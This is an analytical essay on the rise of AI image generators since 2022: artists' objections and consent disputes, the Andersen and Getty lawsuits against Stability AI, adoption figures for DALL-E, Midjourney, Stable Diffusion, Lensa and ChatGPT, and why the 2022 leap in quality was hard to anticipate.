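Newspapers picked up the dispute at the end of August, after Jason Allen won $300 in the Colorado State Fair's digital contest for emerging artists with *Théâtre D'opéra Spatial*, a picture he made with Midjourney. Allen, who ran a tabletop game studio, told Roose (2022), in *An A.I.-Generated Picture Won an Art Prize. Artists Aren't Happy*, that he had generated hundreds of images that summer and "couldn't believe what I was seeing".

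He spent roughly 80 hours on the entry, according to Smithsonian magazine's *Art Made With Artificial Intelligence Wins at State Fair*. In a post quoted in AI Business' *Art Generated by AI Wins First Prize at Colorado State Fair*, he said he enlarged the picture with separate software and refined "at least 10%" of it in Photoshop. A local shop then printed it on canvas.

When Allen shared the news online, one Twitter user wrote that people were watching "the death of artistry". Another could see uses for AI art but objected to people calling themselves artists because they had generated some. Both complaints were about the meaning of the craft, whereas the digital artist RJ Palmer had raised training data and jobs on Twitter earlier that month. He wrote that this AI was different because "it's explicitly trained on current working artists", and added that it "wants our jobs".

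Some artists defended Allen, arguing that using Midjourney was no different from using Photoshop and that finding a prompt good enough to win still took human creativity.

The accusation of cheating was weak. Allen had entered as "Jason M. Allen via Midjourney", and the category allowed any artistic practice that used digital technology. But the two judges didn't know that Midjourney was an AI program, so they can't have learned much from the label. Both said afterwards that they would have given him the prize anyway, though it would have been embarrassing to say otherwise. The result is decent evidence that a generated picture, with a lot of human selection and retouching, could beat the work of emerging artists at a state fair, but weak evidence about how one would compare with the work of established professionals. The following year the fair began requiring entrants to disclose any use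 of AI, as Smithsonian magazine's *Art Made With A.I. Won a State Fair Last Year* reported.

Allen commissioned pictures from human artists for his games, and he had tried the generators to see how they compared. That a customer was testing an alternative got less attention than his prize but was probably more worrying for illustrators. He told Roose that artists should direct their anger at companies that replaced them, not at people who used the tools, and then added, "Art is dead, dude. It's over. A.I. won. Humans lost."

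### Greg Rutkowski's name

Rutkowski is a Polish illustrator who paints wizards, castles and dragons in a classical style for clients including Dungeons & Dragons and Magic: The Gathering. By mid-September 2022, less than a month after Stable Diffusion's release, his name had appeared in about 93,000 prompts on Lexica, a website that tracked more than 10 million of the program's pictures. Nearly one in a hundred of those pictures used his name. Picasso, Michelangelo and Leonardo da Vinci each appeared in about 2,000 prompts or fewer. A search of the site for "cat" returned 16,800 pictures, according to The Hustle's *AI can't get enough of this fantasy artist*.

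His name worked well as a prompt partly because he added English descriptions to the pictures he posted online. He did this to help people who use screen readers, but the descriptions also helped the model connect his name with his paintings.

At first Rutkowski thought the attention might bring him a new audience. Then he searched for one of his own pieces and found pictures under his name that he hadn't painted. "It's been just a month. What about in a year?" he asked. He didn't blame the people typing his name, for whom it was "a cool experiment", but said it was starting to look like a threat to his career.

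The count of 93,000 prompts is a poor measure of lost commissions. One enthusiast could have written hundreds of them, hardly any of these people would have hired a leading fantasy illustrator, and many probably added his name to make any picture look more polished. He described a narrower and more plausible harm, which was that an art director who looked him up might find the imitations first. PC Gamer later reported his claim that the count had passed 400,000 and that the copies were burying his originals. Confirming that the originals were being buried would take evidence from search results or clients, because the prompt count doesn't measure it.

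### Asking to be left out

Karla Ortiz, an illustrator in San Francisco, also found her work in Stable Diffusion's training data and began organising other artists. She worried about income, but she told MIT Technology Review that the problem was also personal because art is so closely tied to the artist's identity. She suggested that companies train on pictures in the public domain and form partnerships with artists and museums. That would settle the question of consent, but illustrators might still lose work to a model trained this way.

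In September 2022 artists had no way to opt out. Carolyn Henderson, who manages the career of her husband, the painter Steve Henderson, asked Stability AI to remove his work and said her email was "neither acknowledged nor answered". The company's chief technology officer, Tom Mason, advised artists to contact LAION, which had compiled the list of pictures.

Two Berlin artists, Holly Herndon and Mat Dryhurst, built a website, Have I Been Trained, that let people check whether their work was among the 5.8 billion pictures on LAION's list. They were also working on ways for artists to withdraw their work from future training. The cartoonist Sarah Andersen tried the site and found enough of her comics to fill her computer screen. But taking a picture off the list does not change a model already trained on it, and by then thousands of people had Stable Diffusion on their own machines.

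Some websites acted before the AI companies. Newgrounds, a long-running community for amateur art and games, banned generated images. Getty Images, which licenses photographs and illustrations, also banned them, but The Hustle attributed this to fear of copyright trouble, so Getty was protecting itself at least as much as its contributors. Pixiv, the main Japanese site for illustrators, instead announced tags that would let users filter generated pictures out of searches and popularity rankings.

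### Models of a single artist

Typing an artist's name worked only if their pictures were common in the training data. DreamBooth, a technique that Google researchers announced on 26 August, removed this limit. It further trains a finished model on as few as three to five pictures of one subject or style, and ties them to a word that people can then use in prompts.

Google released no code because it worried that people would use the method to mislead others. Eleven days later, an engineer at Amazon's cloud-computing business published a version for Stable Diffusion. Withholding the code made little difference once outsiders could imitate the method, as had happened with the first DALL-E in 2021. The technology writer Andy Baio trained a model on 30 photographs of himself in about 20 minutes, for 40 cents.

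On 3 October the South Korean comic artist Kim Jung Gi, famous for drawing huge, intricate scenes from memory in front of an audience, died suddenly at the age of 47. Within days a former game developer known as 5you collected Kim's drawings from Google Images, trained a model on them and shared it as a tribute. Nieman Lab's *AI-generated art sparks furious backlash from Japan's anime community* (2022) describes the results as eerily accurate in style, apart from some warping. Artists were furious. The cartoonist Kori Michele Handwerker wrote that artists "are not just a 'style'", and 5you said he had received death threats. Because Kim had died, the anger was about consent and respect rather than his loss of income.

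The illustrator Hollie Mengert learned from an email that someone had trained an image model on her work. In *Invasive Diffusion*, Baio (2022) interviewed her and the model's creator, Ogbogu Kalu, a Nigerian engineering student in Canada. Kalu had used 32 of her illustrations. The training took two and a half hours and cost less than $2.

Mengert said she would have refused if he had asked. She couldn't have agreed anyway, because clients such as Disney and Penguin Random House owned some of the pictures. It bothered her most that people had to type her name to use the model. She thought of herself as someone who drew relatable characters, and she didn't see that in the results. They copied brush textures and colours, which she considered "the most surface-level area of art" and not what got an illustrator hired.

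Kalu defended himself mostly on legal grounds, arguing that nobody can own a style, that the model didn't store Mengert's pictures, and that courts would probably allow the training. He also saw no moral difference between copying one living artist and using Stable Diffusion at all, because he thought both contributed to the destruction of the industry. He hesitated only when Baio asked whether an artist should have a say. This case was different, he said, because it "directly uses the work of the artists themselves to replace them". After hearing how Mengert felt, he took her name off the model. Two days later he released another, trained on 40 pictures by the comic artist James Daly III.

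Kalu is right that there is a continuum, but that doesn't make the difference arbitrary. Kalu's model would have nothing left without Mengert's work, while Stable Diffusion would hardly change if one artist were removed from its collection of two billion pictures.

#### Japan

Some of the fiercest reactions of 2022 came from Japan, even though its comics industry has long tolerated copying. Fans there draw and sell their own comics about other people's characters, and publishers mostly allow it because the fan comics keep the originals popular.

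In August the company Radius5 launched Mimic, which let illustrators upload their own drawings and generate more in the same style. Radius5 had recruited five artists to try it, and critics abused them online the day it launched. The company asked people to stop, then suspended the service within hours because users were uploading other artists' drawings and nothing stopped them. The slogan "No AI Learning" spread on Japanese Twitter. In October a similar row broke out over NovelAI's image generator, which was very good at imitating anime. People then began to suspect individual artists of using AI, and one artist posted screenshots of the layers in her drawing software to show she had done the work herself.

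These artists had not objected to fan comics, which also copy other people's characters, so copying alone doesn't explain their opposition to image generators. One difference is effort, since a fan who draws someone else's character has to learn to draw and spends hours on each page. The illustrator Haruka Fukui named another, the fear of losing commissions. Japanese law offered little help, because a 2018 change let companies train models on copyrighted pictures without permission.

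### Artists who used the tools

Fukui had also considered using AI as an aid in her own work. She expected the technology to transform her industry and saw lower costs as both a benefit and a danger. She didn't plan to sue anyone who imitated her drawings for private use, but would consider suing if they made money from the imitations after she had objected.

Kalu was enthusiastic for a different reason. He wanted to make a series of comic books, which he estimated would take him years alone, even if he could write and draw. For people like him, the programs didn't replace an illustrator, because they wouldn't have hired one anyway.

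Herndon and Dryhurst went furthest in trying to combine the two attitudes. While helping artists to opt out, they also invited the public to make pictures of Herndon. For *xhairymutantx*, a 2024 work commissioned by the Whitney Museum in New York, they trained a model that drew her with enormous red hair. According to the Whitney Museum's *xhairymutantx*, visitors could use the model for fun, and the museum's website would host the results with the caption "Holly Herndon" so that later AI systems might learn from them. If companies were going to train on her name anyway, she could at least influence what their models learned. The same year, the pair recorded choirs across Britain for an exhibition in which the singers shared control of the recordings used for training. They seem to have objected to training without consent, but not to training itself or to machines that make art.

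Public funding suggests that such artists were not rare. Goldsmiths' *Report reveals creative engagement with AI* describes 194 AI-related projects that Arts Council England funded between 2019 and 2025, for almost £4 million in total, an average of around £20,000 each. But the count includes projects that examined AI's effects on society, so some of the money went to critics of the technology.

Some artists who worked with AI were also uneasy about it. In *Navigating the automation of the arts*, Frątczak, Ochu and colleagues (2026) studied 14 British artists, curators and organisers in 2022 and 2023 through interviews, focus groups and observation. All worked with AI in some way, in fields from music to installation, and most thought the way it was developing conflicted with their values. The sample is too small to show what share of artists felt this way. Most participants were also the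 kind of practitioner who doesn't depend on commercial commissions, so losing income to a generator was perhaps less of a threat to them than to an illustrator who works for publishers.

### Sarah Andersen and the first lawsuit

At the end of December 2022, Andersen, who draws the comic strip *Sarah's Scribbles*, explained in *The Alt-Right Manipulated My Comic. Then A.I. Claimed It* (Andersen, 2022) why the generators disturbed her. She recalled that users of the forum 4chan had begun editing her comics in 2016 to add neo-Nazi messages, which some people believed she had written. Someone also made a font from her handwriting. But each fake took a person some time to make, which let her keep ahead of them. In October 2022 a fan sent her a picture made by typing her name into a generator, and she realised that this limit would soon disappear.

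She said none of the generators she had tried could imitate her well enough to threaten her career directly, although she expected that to change. She also said many artists could accept the technology itself but were shocked by how little thought its makers had given to their work. Their surprise was more about how the generators were built than when they arrived, since even an artist who had predicted in 2020 how good the pictures would be might not have expected to find their own portfolio in the training data.

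In January 2023, Andersen and other artists filed a lawsuit whose defendants are Stability AI, Midjourney, the art website DeviantArt and Runway. ChatGPT Is Eating the World (2026), a blog that follows such cases, calls it the first copyright lawsuit against companies that make generative AI.

### Why lost work is hard to prove

The artists who spoke up in 2022, including Rutkowski and Fukui, mostly said they were afraid of losing income. Andersen wrote that some artists were already having real trouble making a living, but her example was that imitations could confuse Rutkowski's clients.

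An illustrator usually can't know why a client stopped calling. Hollie Mengert, for example, might blame Midjourney for a quiet month that had another cause, or never learn that a client had switched to it. Commission counts from before and after 2022 would be better evidence than illustrators' impressions, though the counts could also change for reasons unrelated to AI.

An illustrator who is fully booked may still feel that the work matters less than it did, and even a perfect count of commissions would not measure that.

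### The lawsuits in late 2026

Almost four years after the artists sued, neither their case nor Getty's two cases against Stability AI have resolved whether companies may train image generators on other people's pictures without permission.

| Case | Result so far | What comes next |
|---|---|---|
| Andersen v. Stability AI, California | The main copyright claims can proceed | Hearing on 29 September 2027; no trial date |
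| Getty v. Stability AI, England | Getty lost on copyright in November 2025 | The Court of Appeal considers one question |
| Getty v. Stability AI, California | The judge dismissed one of seven claims | Jury trial on 18 January 2028 |

Judge William Orrick first ruled in the artists' case in October 2023. He was the first federal judge to consider a challenge to such claims, according to Ball, Lalla and colleagues in *Artist's Copyright Claim against Stability AI Moves Forward*. In August 2024 he accepted two of the artists' theories as plausible. According to NYU JIPEL, a law journal at New York University, the first theory is that the model is itself an infringing copy because it contains the artists' works in a transformed form, and the second is that giving people the model therefore amounts to distributing the works. Both depend on whether the model contains the pictures in some form,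 a question the judge left for later.

The trial was once due to start in September 2026. The judge granted two extensions that year, both at the artists' request. In September 2027 he will hear arguments on whether the plaintiffs can represent other artists and whether he can decide any of the claims without a trial. PayAuthors' *Judge Orrick pushes the class certification and summary judgment hearing* (2026) quotes his warning that he does not expect to grant further extensions. All four companies still face copyright claims, and Midjourney also faces claims under the Lanham Act, the American law on trade marks and false endorsement.

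Getty's English case depended on a similar question. Getty had also challenged the training itself, but it dropped that claim during the trial because there was no evidence that the training had happened in Britain, according to Hogan Lovells' *Getty Images (US) Inc v. Stability AI Ltd (High Court)*. In the High Court's *Getty Images (US), Inc & Ors v Stability AI Ltd*, the judge asked for the order to record that Getty had fought the claims to the end of the trial "and then abandoned" them, so that nobody would think she had ruled on them.

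That left the claim that Stability AI had brought an "infringing copy" into the country by making the model available there. The judge rejected it, finding that Stable Diffusion doesn't store the pictures it learned from. Getty argues that an article can be an infringing copy without containing one, and Tobitt (2025) reports that the judge allowed an appeal because the point could have far-reaching effects on AI models and other software. Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty's appeal won't address all UK AI copyright questions* notes that Getty took it to the Court of Appeal in 2026. Even if Getty wins, the court won't decide whether the training was lawful.

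Researchers recovered some training pictures from Stable Diffusion, which shows that the claim that "it stores nothing" is too strong. But such pictures were rare, and an artist would need to show that her own were among those recovered, or persuade a court that a much looser trace of her work is enough.

Most of Getty's claims in its American case against Stability AI survived a challenge in April, according to Weld's *Judge Lets Getty's TM Claims Against Stability AI Proceed* (2026). They include the complaint that Stable Diffusion produces garbled pictures with Getty's trade mark on them. The US District Court for the Northern District of California set the trial date in its *Case Management and Scheduling Order* (2025), and the judge planned to hear the main motions in July 2027, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Judge Thompson sets scheduling order in Getty Images v. Stability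 AI* (2025).

Meanwhile, in June 2026 Getty announced a licensing deal that lets OpenAI display its pictures. Gould (2026), in *Why is the world's largest image library partnering with OpenAI?*, thought this raised questions about the fair treatment of artists. Two companies can agree a licence without consulting the photographers and illustrators whose pictures are in the library.

Copyright law is also poorly suited to artists' complaints about lost income. In 2026 a freelance artist accused the publisher Hachette of using AI to make book covers derived from his pictures. A New York judge dismissed the claims for now because he had not shown that the covers were substantially similar to his art, according to Law360's *Hachette Gets AI Book Cover IP Claims Tossed, For Now*. An illustrator can lose work to AI even when the images a publisher generates look nothing like hers.

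## How fast the public took up the tools

Millions of people tried the image generators in 2022. According to OpenAI's *DALL·E API now available in public beta* (2022), more than 3 million people were using DALL-E 2 by 3 November. Stability AI (2022) announced in October that people had made over 170 million pictures on DreamStudio, its website for Stable Diffusion. The app-tracking company Sensor Tower estimated that Lensa, a photo app that turned selfies into painted portraits, was downloaded more than 12 million times in 11 days in December.

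| Date in 2022 | Tool | Figure | What it counts | Who gave it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June | DALL-E mini | Up to 50,000 a day | Pictures | Hugging Face, which hosted it |
| 2 August | Midjourney | About 1 million | Members of its Discord server | David Holz, its founder |
| 28 September | DALL-E 2 | Over 1.5 million | People "actively creating" | OpenAI |
| 28 September | DALL-E 2 | Over 2 million a day | Pictures | OpenAI |
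| 17 October | DreamStudio | Well over 1 million | Registered users | Stability AI |
| October | Stable Diffusion | Over 10 million | Daily users "across all channels" | Emad Mostaque, head of Stability AI |
| 3 November | DALL-E 2 | Over 4 million a day | Pictures | OpenAI |
| 1–11 December | Lensa | 12.6 million | Downloads | Sensor Tower (estimate) |

The table doesn't show which tool was most popular, because downloads, registrations and a day's use are different measures. Adding up the rows would also overstate the number of users, since someone who tried DALL-E 2, joined Midjourney's server and installed Lensa would be counted three times.

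### What the figures mean

Until OpenAI ended the DALL-E 2 waitlist in late September, the number of users depended mainly on how many people it let in. At the May rate of 1,000 a week, admitting a million people would have taken 19 years. In July, OpenAI decided to invite that many within weeks, and The Decoder reported that DALL-E 2 had passed a million users by early September. The growth after the waitlist ended is better evidence of demand. The number of users rose from 1.5 million to 3 million in 36 days.

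OpenAI didn't define "actively creating", but most of these people can't have been very active. Two million pictures a day from 1.5 million users is 1.3 pictures each. Since a prompt returned four pictures, the average user entered about one prompt every three days, or ten a month, fewer than the 15 free prompts OpenAI gave people each month after their first. The November figures give the same average.

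The million that Holz cites in The Verge's *An engine for the imagination* is a count of members, who could join Midjourney's server, look around and never return. Discord later wrote that the server had over 10 million members, with about a million online at any given time. "Online" meant only that they had Discord open. In large servers generally, about 90% of such connections belonged to people who weren't looking at that server. If Midjourney's was typical, about 100,000 of its 10 million members had it open at a given moment. Holz gives a more useful figure in The Decoder's *Midjourney CEO*, where he says that several hundred thousand customers were making millions of pictures a day.

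The claim of 10 million daily users for Stable Diffusion is the weakest in the table. It comes from Mostaque, as quoted in Bloomberg News' *Digital Media Firm Stability AI Raises Funds at $1 Billion Value*, and his company's press release about the same funding left it out. He told Bloomberg that DreamStudio had 1.5 million users. Even if they all used it every day, another 8.5 million people would have to be using Stable Diffusion daily on their own computers or through other companies' apps for the claim to hold. Mostaque gave no method for counting them, and Stability AI doesn't receive usage data from copies people run on their own computers.

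A year later, Platformer's *How to see the future using DALL-E 3* reported that Stable Diffusion had "reached 10 million users", without specifying daily users or attributing the figure to Mostaque. It also reported 15 million users for Midjourney. That was probably Midjourney's Discord membership, which The Decoder had reported as 14.8 million.

Sensor Tower's estimates of Lensa's downloads don't quite agree with each other. PetaPixel's *Photo Editing App Soars to Top of Apple Charts* (2022) quoted 1.6 million for all of November. Eight days later, 9to5Mac (2022) quoted 1.8 million for the last 11 days of that month alone, so Sensor Tower had presumably revised its estimate. The discrepancy is small compared with the rise from October, when Lensa had only 219,000 downloads.

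Downloads then fell as steeply as they had risen. According to Statista, they dropped 93%, from 19.3 million in December to 1.4 million in January 2023. But many people had paid for their portraits, which is stronger evidence of interest than a download. Ariel (2023), in *Is the Ride Over for Lensa AI (and AI-Generated Art)?*, estimated that the app earned $37.5 million in 60 days, after Apple's and Google's fees.

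The Decoder, citing Hugging Face, reported that DALL-E mini made 50,000 pictures a day, which is surprisingly low for a program that was all over social media in June. The program showed its results in grids of nine, and it isn't clear whether a grid counted as one picture or nine. Either way, far more people probably saw its pictures than made any.

### What people asked for and how often they came back

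Two studies of real prompts give a closer view of the early users. *DiffusionDB* (Wang, Montoya and colleagues, 2022) collected 14 million pictures that people made from 1.8 million different prompts on Stable Diffusion's Discord server in August 2022. *A Prompt Log Analysis of Text-to-Image Generation Systems* (Xie, Pan and colleagues, 2023) compared those prompts with about 145,000 typed on Midjourney's server between 20 June and 17 July 2022.

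Most of the common requests on Stable Diffusion's server were for art or photographs, and the photographs were mainly of objects or celebrities. More than 65,000 pictures had Donald Trump's name in the prompt and more than 48,000 had Joe Biden's, together less than 1% of the collection. Wang and colleagues also found sexual prompts about female celebrities, although the server's rules banned them.

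The most widely used prompts were short, such as "dream" (133 people), "test" (86) and "cat" (69). In longer prompts, 32 people asked for a Lego set of the FBI's raid on Mar-a-Lago, Trump's home in Florida, 23 asked for an avocado armchair like DALL-E's, and 18 asked for the actress Emma Watson as an avocado chair. People seem to have tested the program with pictures they had already seen, and then with jokes.

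To measure how often users returned, Xie and colleagues grouped a user's prompts into one session if each came less than 30 minutes after the one before.

| | Midjourney | Stable Diffusion |
|---|---|---|
| Users in the data | 1,665 | 10,380 |
| Median sessions per user | 2 | 9 |
| Median prompts per session | 4 | 5 |
| Median prompts per user | 12 | 62 |
| Average prompts per user | 87 | 213 |
| Most prompts from one user | 2,493 | 19,556 |

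The averages are much higher than the medians because a few people used the programs constantly. One person entered the same Stable Diffusion prompt 1,010 times, presumably to see how the results varied. At least half of the Midjourney users had no more than two sessions in four weeks. But Midjourney had opened to the public only five days before the data ended, so the newest users had little time to come back.

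The Stable Diffusion users were unusually active, making about 1,350 pictures each in a month, compared with about 40 for the average DALL-E 2 user in September. They had access before the public did, and Wang and colleagues thought they were probably enthusiasts who had tried other image generators. Their habits are therefore poor evidence of what the general public did.

Within a session, though, both groups entered four or five prompts, compared with one query in a typical search-engine session. They often swapped just a word or two between prompts, such as "cat" for "dog" or "red" for "blue". Xie and colleagues took many of these changes as a sign that users were exploring what the program could do, without a particular picture in mind.

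### Why the tools spread so quickly

Boris Dayma, a machine-learning engineer, built DALL-E mini in July 2021 for an event run by Google and Hugging Face. It was free from the start, but for almost a year its users were mostly people interested in AI. Dayma kept improving it, and he guessed in an interview with Al-Sibai, *The Creator of That Viral Image Generating AI*, that it spread once it had reached "a certain threshold of quality".

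People took up DALL-E mini in June 2022 even though its pictures were still blurry. They could recognise celebrities in them, and the program had begun to handle more complicated requests. Rao, in *How the author of DALL-E Mini created the ultimate meme maker*, mentions Yoda robbing a liquor store and an octopus assembling Ikea furniture. The pictures were too blurry for a publisher to use, but people found them funny and shared them.

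Midjourney's design encouraged sharing. Holz told The Verge that when his team first tested the technology, in September 2021, people using it alone didn't know what to ask for. They typed "dog", then perhaps "pink dog", and then left. In a group, one person would type "dog", another "space dog" and a third "Aztec space dog". So Midjourney showed everyone's prompts and pictures in public channels unless a customer paid extra for privacy. Newcomers could copy a prompt they liked and change it. Discord says that at one point each paying subscriber could also invite five friends.

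People took up the tools quickly partly because they could start without learning anything. Willison described DALL-E 2 as a text box to type in, and he usually reached his daily limit of 50 pictures by lunchtime. The 2021 notebooks had been less inviting because users had to run the code themselves.

Most of the tools were free to try. DALL-E mini cost nothing, Midjourney offered a free trial, and DALL-E 2's free credits were worth about 200 pictures in the first month. Lensa charged for its portraits and still had the fastest growth in the table, so a low price was evidently good enough. Lensa was also even easier to use than a text box, because users uploaded 10 to 20 photographs of themselves instead of writing a prompt, and the portraits were of a subject they cared about.

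Lensa's maker, Prisma Labs, could offer this because Stability AI had published Stable Diffusion's weights. A company with a photo app and millions of customers no longer had to develop an image generator or wait for OpenAI to sell it access. Appfigures estimated that the five most popular AI art apps other than Lensa reached 11 million devices after Lensa became popular, compared with about a million in an equal period before. Advertising accounted for some of the increase.

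### ChatGPT and the image release of March 2025

ChatGPT came out on 30 November 2022, just as Lensa was taking off. Altman said ChatGPT reached a million users in five days (Morris, 2025, *Sam Altman says 1 million people signed up for ChatGPT*). The table compares this with how long other tools took.

| Tool | Time to gain about a million | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| DALL-E 2, from the July beta | About seven weeks | Users, by invitation |
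| Midjourney, from the July open beta | About three weeks | Discord members, including earlier ones |
| ChatGPT, from its launch | Five days | Users |
| Lensa, early December 2022 | Less than a day, on average | Downloads |
| ChatGPT, 31 March 2025 | One hour | New users |

For a week or so, Lensa was gaining downloads faster than ChatGPT was gaining users, but its boom ended within weeks. The bank UBS estimated that ChatGPT had 100 million monthly users in January 2023, two months after its launch, and about 13 million visitors a day. DALL-E 2, by comparison, had 1.5 million users ten weeks after its beta began. The UBS estimate also casts doubt on Mostaque's figure of 10 million users a day, which would have made Stable Diffusion nearly as popular as ChatGPT at the same point after launch.

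In late March 2025, OpenAI added a new image generator to ChatGPT, and people used it to redraw their photographs in the style of the Japanese animation company Studio Ghibli. OpenAI's *Introducing our latest image generation model in the API* (2025) says that over 130 million users made more than 700 million pictures in the first week. Brad Lightcap, the company's chief operating officer, first posted the figures, according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT's image generation explodes with 700M creations in first week*.

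That is about 100 million pictures a day, 25 times as many as DALL-E 2 was making in November 2022. Much of the difference comes from the size of the audience, since ChatGPT's users already had accounts and could simply ask for a picture.

ChatGPT's users in 2025 made fewer pictures each than DALL-E 2's users had, but they probably made more requests. They made about 5 pictures each in that week, while DALL-E 2's users had averaged about 9 a week. DALL-E 2 returned four pictures for every prompt, so its users had entered only two or three prompts a week, whereas ChatGPT usually makes one picture at a time.

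### What the makers had planned for

Dayma, who had not planned for a large audience, told Al-Sibai that he was surprised by how fast DALL-E mini grew. The server was overloaded, so he had to put his next model on hold. He also had not foreseen how people would use the program. His most creative test prompt had been "the Eiffel Tower on the moon", and he learned from strangers that it could make memes.

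According to Discord's article, Midjourney's growth surpassed all of its team's expectations. The article advertises building a business on Discord, so Discord had a reason to make the growth sound dramatic. But Midjourney's server did reach Discord's limit of a million members within three months of the end of private testing, and Discord's engineers had to rework their systems to let it grow further. If either company had expected so many people, the engineers would probably have started that work earlier.

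Holz reportedly began buying graphics cards in bulk in 2021 because he expected them to become scarce and expensive. By the summer of 2022, he thought there wouldn't be enough computers if even ten million people wanted a service like his. He was too pessimistic. Less than three years later, 130 million people used ChatGPT's image generator in one week.

Ramesh, at OpenAI, had thought of DALL-E 2 as just an update. By July, at least a million people were on the company's waitlist. The waitlist let OpenAI control how quickly it gave people access, and the invitations went out more or less on schedule.

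OpenAI was less well prepared for demand in 2025, even though it had far more experience and money by then. It announced that its new image generator would be available to all ChatGPT users, then had to postpone access for free users because so many people wanted it. Altman asked users to "please chill on generating images" because his staff needed sleep.

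## Why the jump was hard to anticipate

Boris Dayma and Aditya Ramesh had worked with their own systems for months before the public tried them, yet the public's response still surprised them both. Lack of access therefore can't be the whole reason so few people anticipated the 2022 jump. At least six explanations fit some of the facts. They can all be partly true, but each implies who should have been surprised and by what, and the record supports some much better than others.

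### The parts matured separately

Making a convincing picture from a prompt required a generator that could make realistic pictures, a way to connect words with pictures, and a way to make the generator follow the words. People may have missed the leap because these parts matured separately. If so, each part should have been visible in advance, and combining them should have improved results more than progress on any one of them suggested.

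In the introduction to the GLIDE paper, Nichol and colleagues describe two lines of research. Image generators that took no prompt could sometimes make pictures that people couldn't tell from photographs, while text-to-image models accepted any sentence but could not yet make photorealistic pictures that captured everything in it. GLIDE combined the two approaches, and raters strongly preferred its images to those from the first DALL-E.

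Older technologies have made similar jumps. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) reports on a search for sudden advances in 38 trends. Ships were the fastest way to cross the Atlantic until 1919, and liners had been getting gradually faster for about eighty years. Aeroplanes were getting faster too, but they couldn't compete for the record until they could fly about 1,600 miles without landing. The first to do so averaged about four times the liners' record speed. Planes' range had finally become long enough for years of improvement in their speed to affect the record all at once.

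The realism of image generators was like the speed of those planes, because for years it was no use to people who wanted to create images from a prompt. But Grace also argues that people could have predicted some of these jumps. An unpowered missile has to travel extremely fast to cross an ocean, and rockets were improving faster than planes. Someone watching both trends could have forecast that the time needed to send a weapon across the Atlantic would drop abruptly once a rocket could fly that far. Similarly, someone watching the generators that took no prompt could have guessed that text-to-image generation would improve abruptly once they accepted prompts.

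At least two people knew about all the parts. Hogarth and Benaich (2021) covered diffusion, CLIP and DALL-E within four slides of their *State of AI Report*, published on 12 October 2021, and called diffusion models "a serious new adversary" for GANs. A few slides later they described the Unreal Engine trick for improving prompts. They ended with eight predictions for the next 12 months, on subjects such as the stock-market value of the chip-equipment maker ASML, but none mentioned image generation. This supports the explanation only weakly, since eight predictions can't cover everything in a 188-slide report.

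This explanation applies only before December 2021. By then OpenAI had combined the parts and publicly described the result, so people no longer had to imagine the combination.

### The standard benchmark hid the change

COCO scores alone were a misleading guide to progress for most of 2021, because they hardly moved even though people greatly preferred the first DALL-E's pictures to those from older models. GLIDE's improvement, however, did show up in the scores.

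Grace measures a jump by asking how many years of earlier progress it equals. The zero-shot FID fell from about 28 in January 2021 to 26.94 in November, or roughly 1.06 points in ten months. GLIDE then lowered it by another 14.7. At the earlier pace, that would have taken

14.7 / 1.06 × 10 ≈ 139 months

or more than 11 years. It took about one month. But if the calculation starts from 27.50, the score that LAFITE's developers listed for DALL-E, the answer is about 22 years. A change of half a point in one score almost doubles the result, so the trend was too short and too flat to extrapolate from.

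Grace's search found ten events that were clearly worth more than a century of earlier progress and five clearly worth between ten and a hundred years. Another 48 looked like jumps of at least ten years, but Grace didn't consider them remarkable because the trends before them were so unclear. GLIDE's effect on COCO scores belongs with those 48.

The benchmark was therefore a poor guide to the pace of progress until December 2021, but it then showed the jump promptly. It can explain why a specialist expected little in the summer of 2021, but not why anyone still watching the scores in January 2022 would have.

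### Laboratories withheld models and selected samples

Secrecy does not fully explain the surprise, because some people inside the laboratories were surprised too. The guidance technique surprised Ramesh's team well before the public's response did.

Secrecy explains the public's surprise better. If OpenAI had put the full GLIDE model on a website in December 2021, most people would have been surprised that winter, and DALL-E 2 would have looked like an improved version with larger images.

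Selected samples should have made the later jump less surprising, because they made the first DALL-E look better than it was and the step to DALL-E 2 look smaller. Selection could have added to the surprise only if readers knew about it and discounted the samples too much, for example by assuming that the next paper's pictures were equally unrepresentative.

The GLIDE paper gave readers a way to avoid this mistake. It opens with selected pictures but later compares the systems on captions from COCO. Nichol and colleagues used CLIP to pick the best of 256 images for DALL-E but did no picking for GLIDE. A careful reader could see that GLIDE's unselected images looked as good as or better than DALL-E's best of 256.

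Summaries of a paper easily lose such details. Hogarth and Benaich mention on their slide that OpenAI used CLIP to rank DALL-E's 32 best pictures, but not that these came from 512 attempts. Someone who knew DALL-E only from the slide would not have known how much it relied on this selection, and so would have underestimated the improvement in a system that didn't need it.

### People compared the pictures with the wrong things

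Many people's idea of machine art came from GAN portraits, and many believed that machines would automate creative work last. If these ideas misled them, the people who knew GAN portraits best, or held that belief most firmly, should have been among the most surprised by the 2022 jump.

Some people who knew about GAN art had low expectations for it, including Hertzmann and the photo editor at *New York Magazine*. But Caselles-Dupré and Gwern both knew GANs well and were optimistic about them. Knowing about GAN art did not in itself lower people's expectations, though it probably did for those who looked at the pictures from a given year and ignored how quickly they were changing.

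The belief about creative work explains why people were surprised by the order of automation, but it explains their surprise about the date less well. Frey and Osborne's figures were about whole jobs, so someone could accept them and still expect good generated pictures by 2022. People may not have separated the two questions, though. A 2021 survey with both questions would show how common the confusion was, but without one we have only a few individual recollections.

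### Steady gains became useful all at once

Suppose Anna wants a picture of a fox for her newsletter, and only 2% of the pictures a program makes are good enough to use. If each attempt has the same independent chance of success, *p*, the expected number of attempts is

1 / *p*

If the chance that a picture is usable rises from 2% to 50%, the average number of attempts a user needs to get a usable one falls from 50 to two. If the program returns four pictures at a time, the chance that at least one is usable rises from 1 − 0.98⁴ ≈ 8% to 1 − 0.5⁴ ≈ 94%.

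The share of usable pictures can rise from 2% to 50% without a huge leap in quality. A usable picture might have to show a fox, in the right pose, with four legs, against a suitable background and in the style of the newsletter. If the program meets each of these five requirements independently with the same probability, the chance of meeting all five is that probability to the fifth power.

| Chance of meeting each requirement | Chance of a usable picture | Expected attempts |
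|---|---|---|
| 45.7% | 2% | 50 |
| 56% | 5.5% | 18 |
| 66% | 12.5% | 8 |
| 77% | 27% | 4 |
| 87% | 50% | 2 |

Each requirement becomes less than twice as likely to be met, while the number of attempts falls to a twenty-fifth of what it was.

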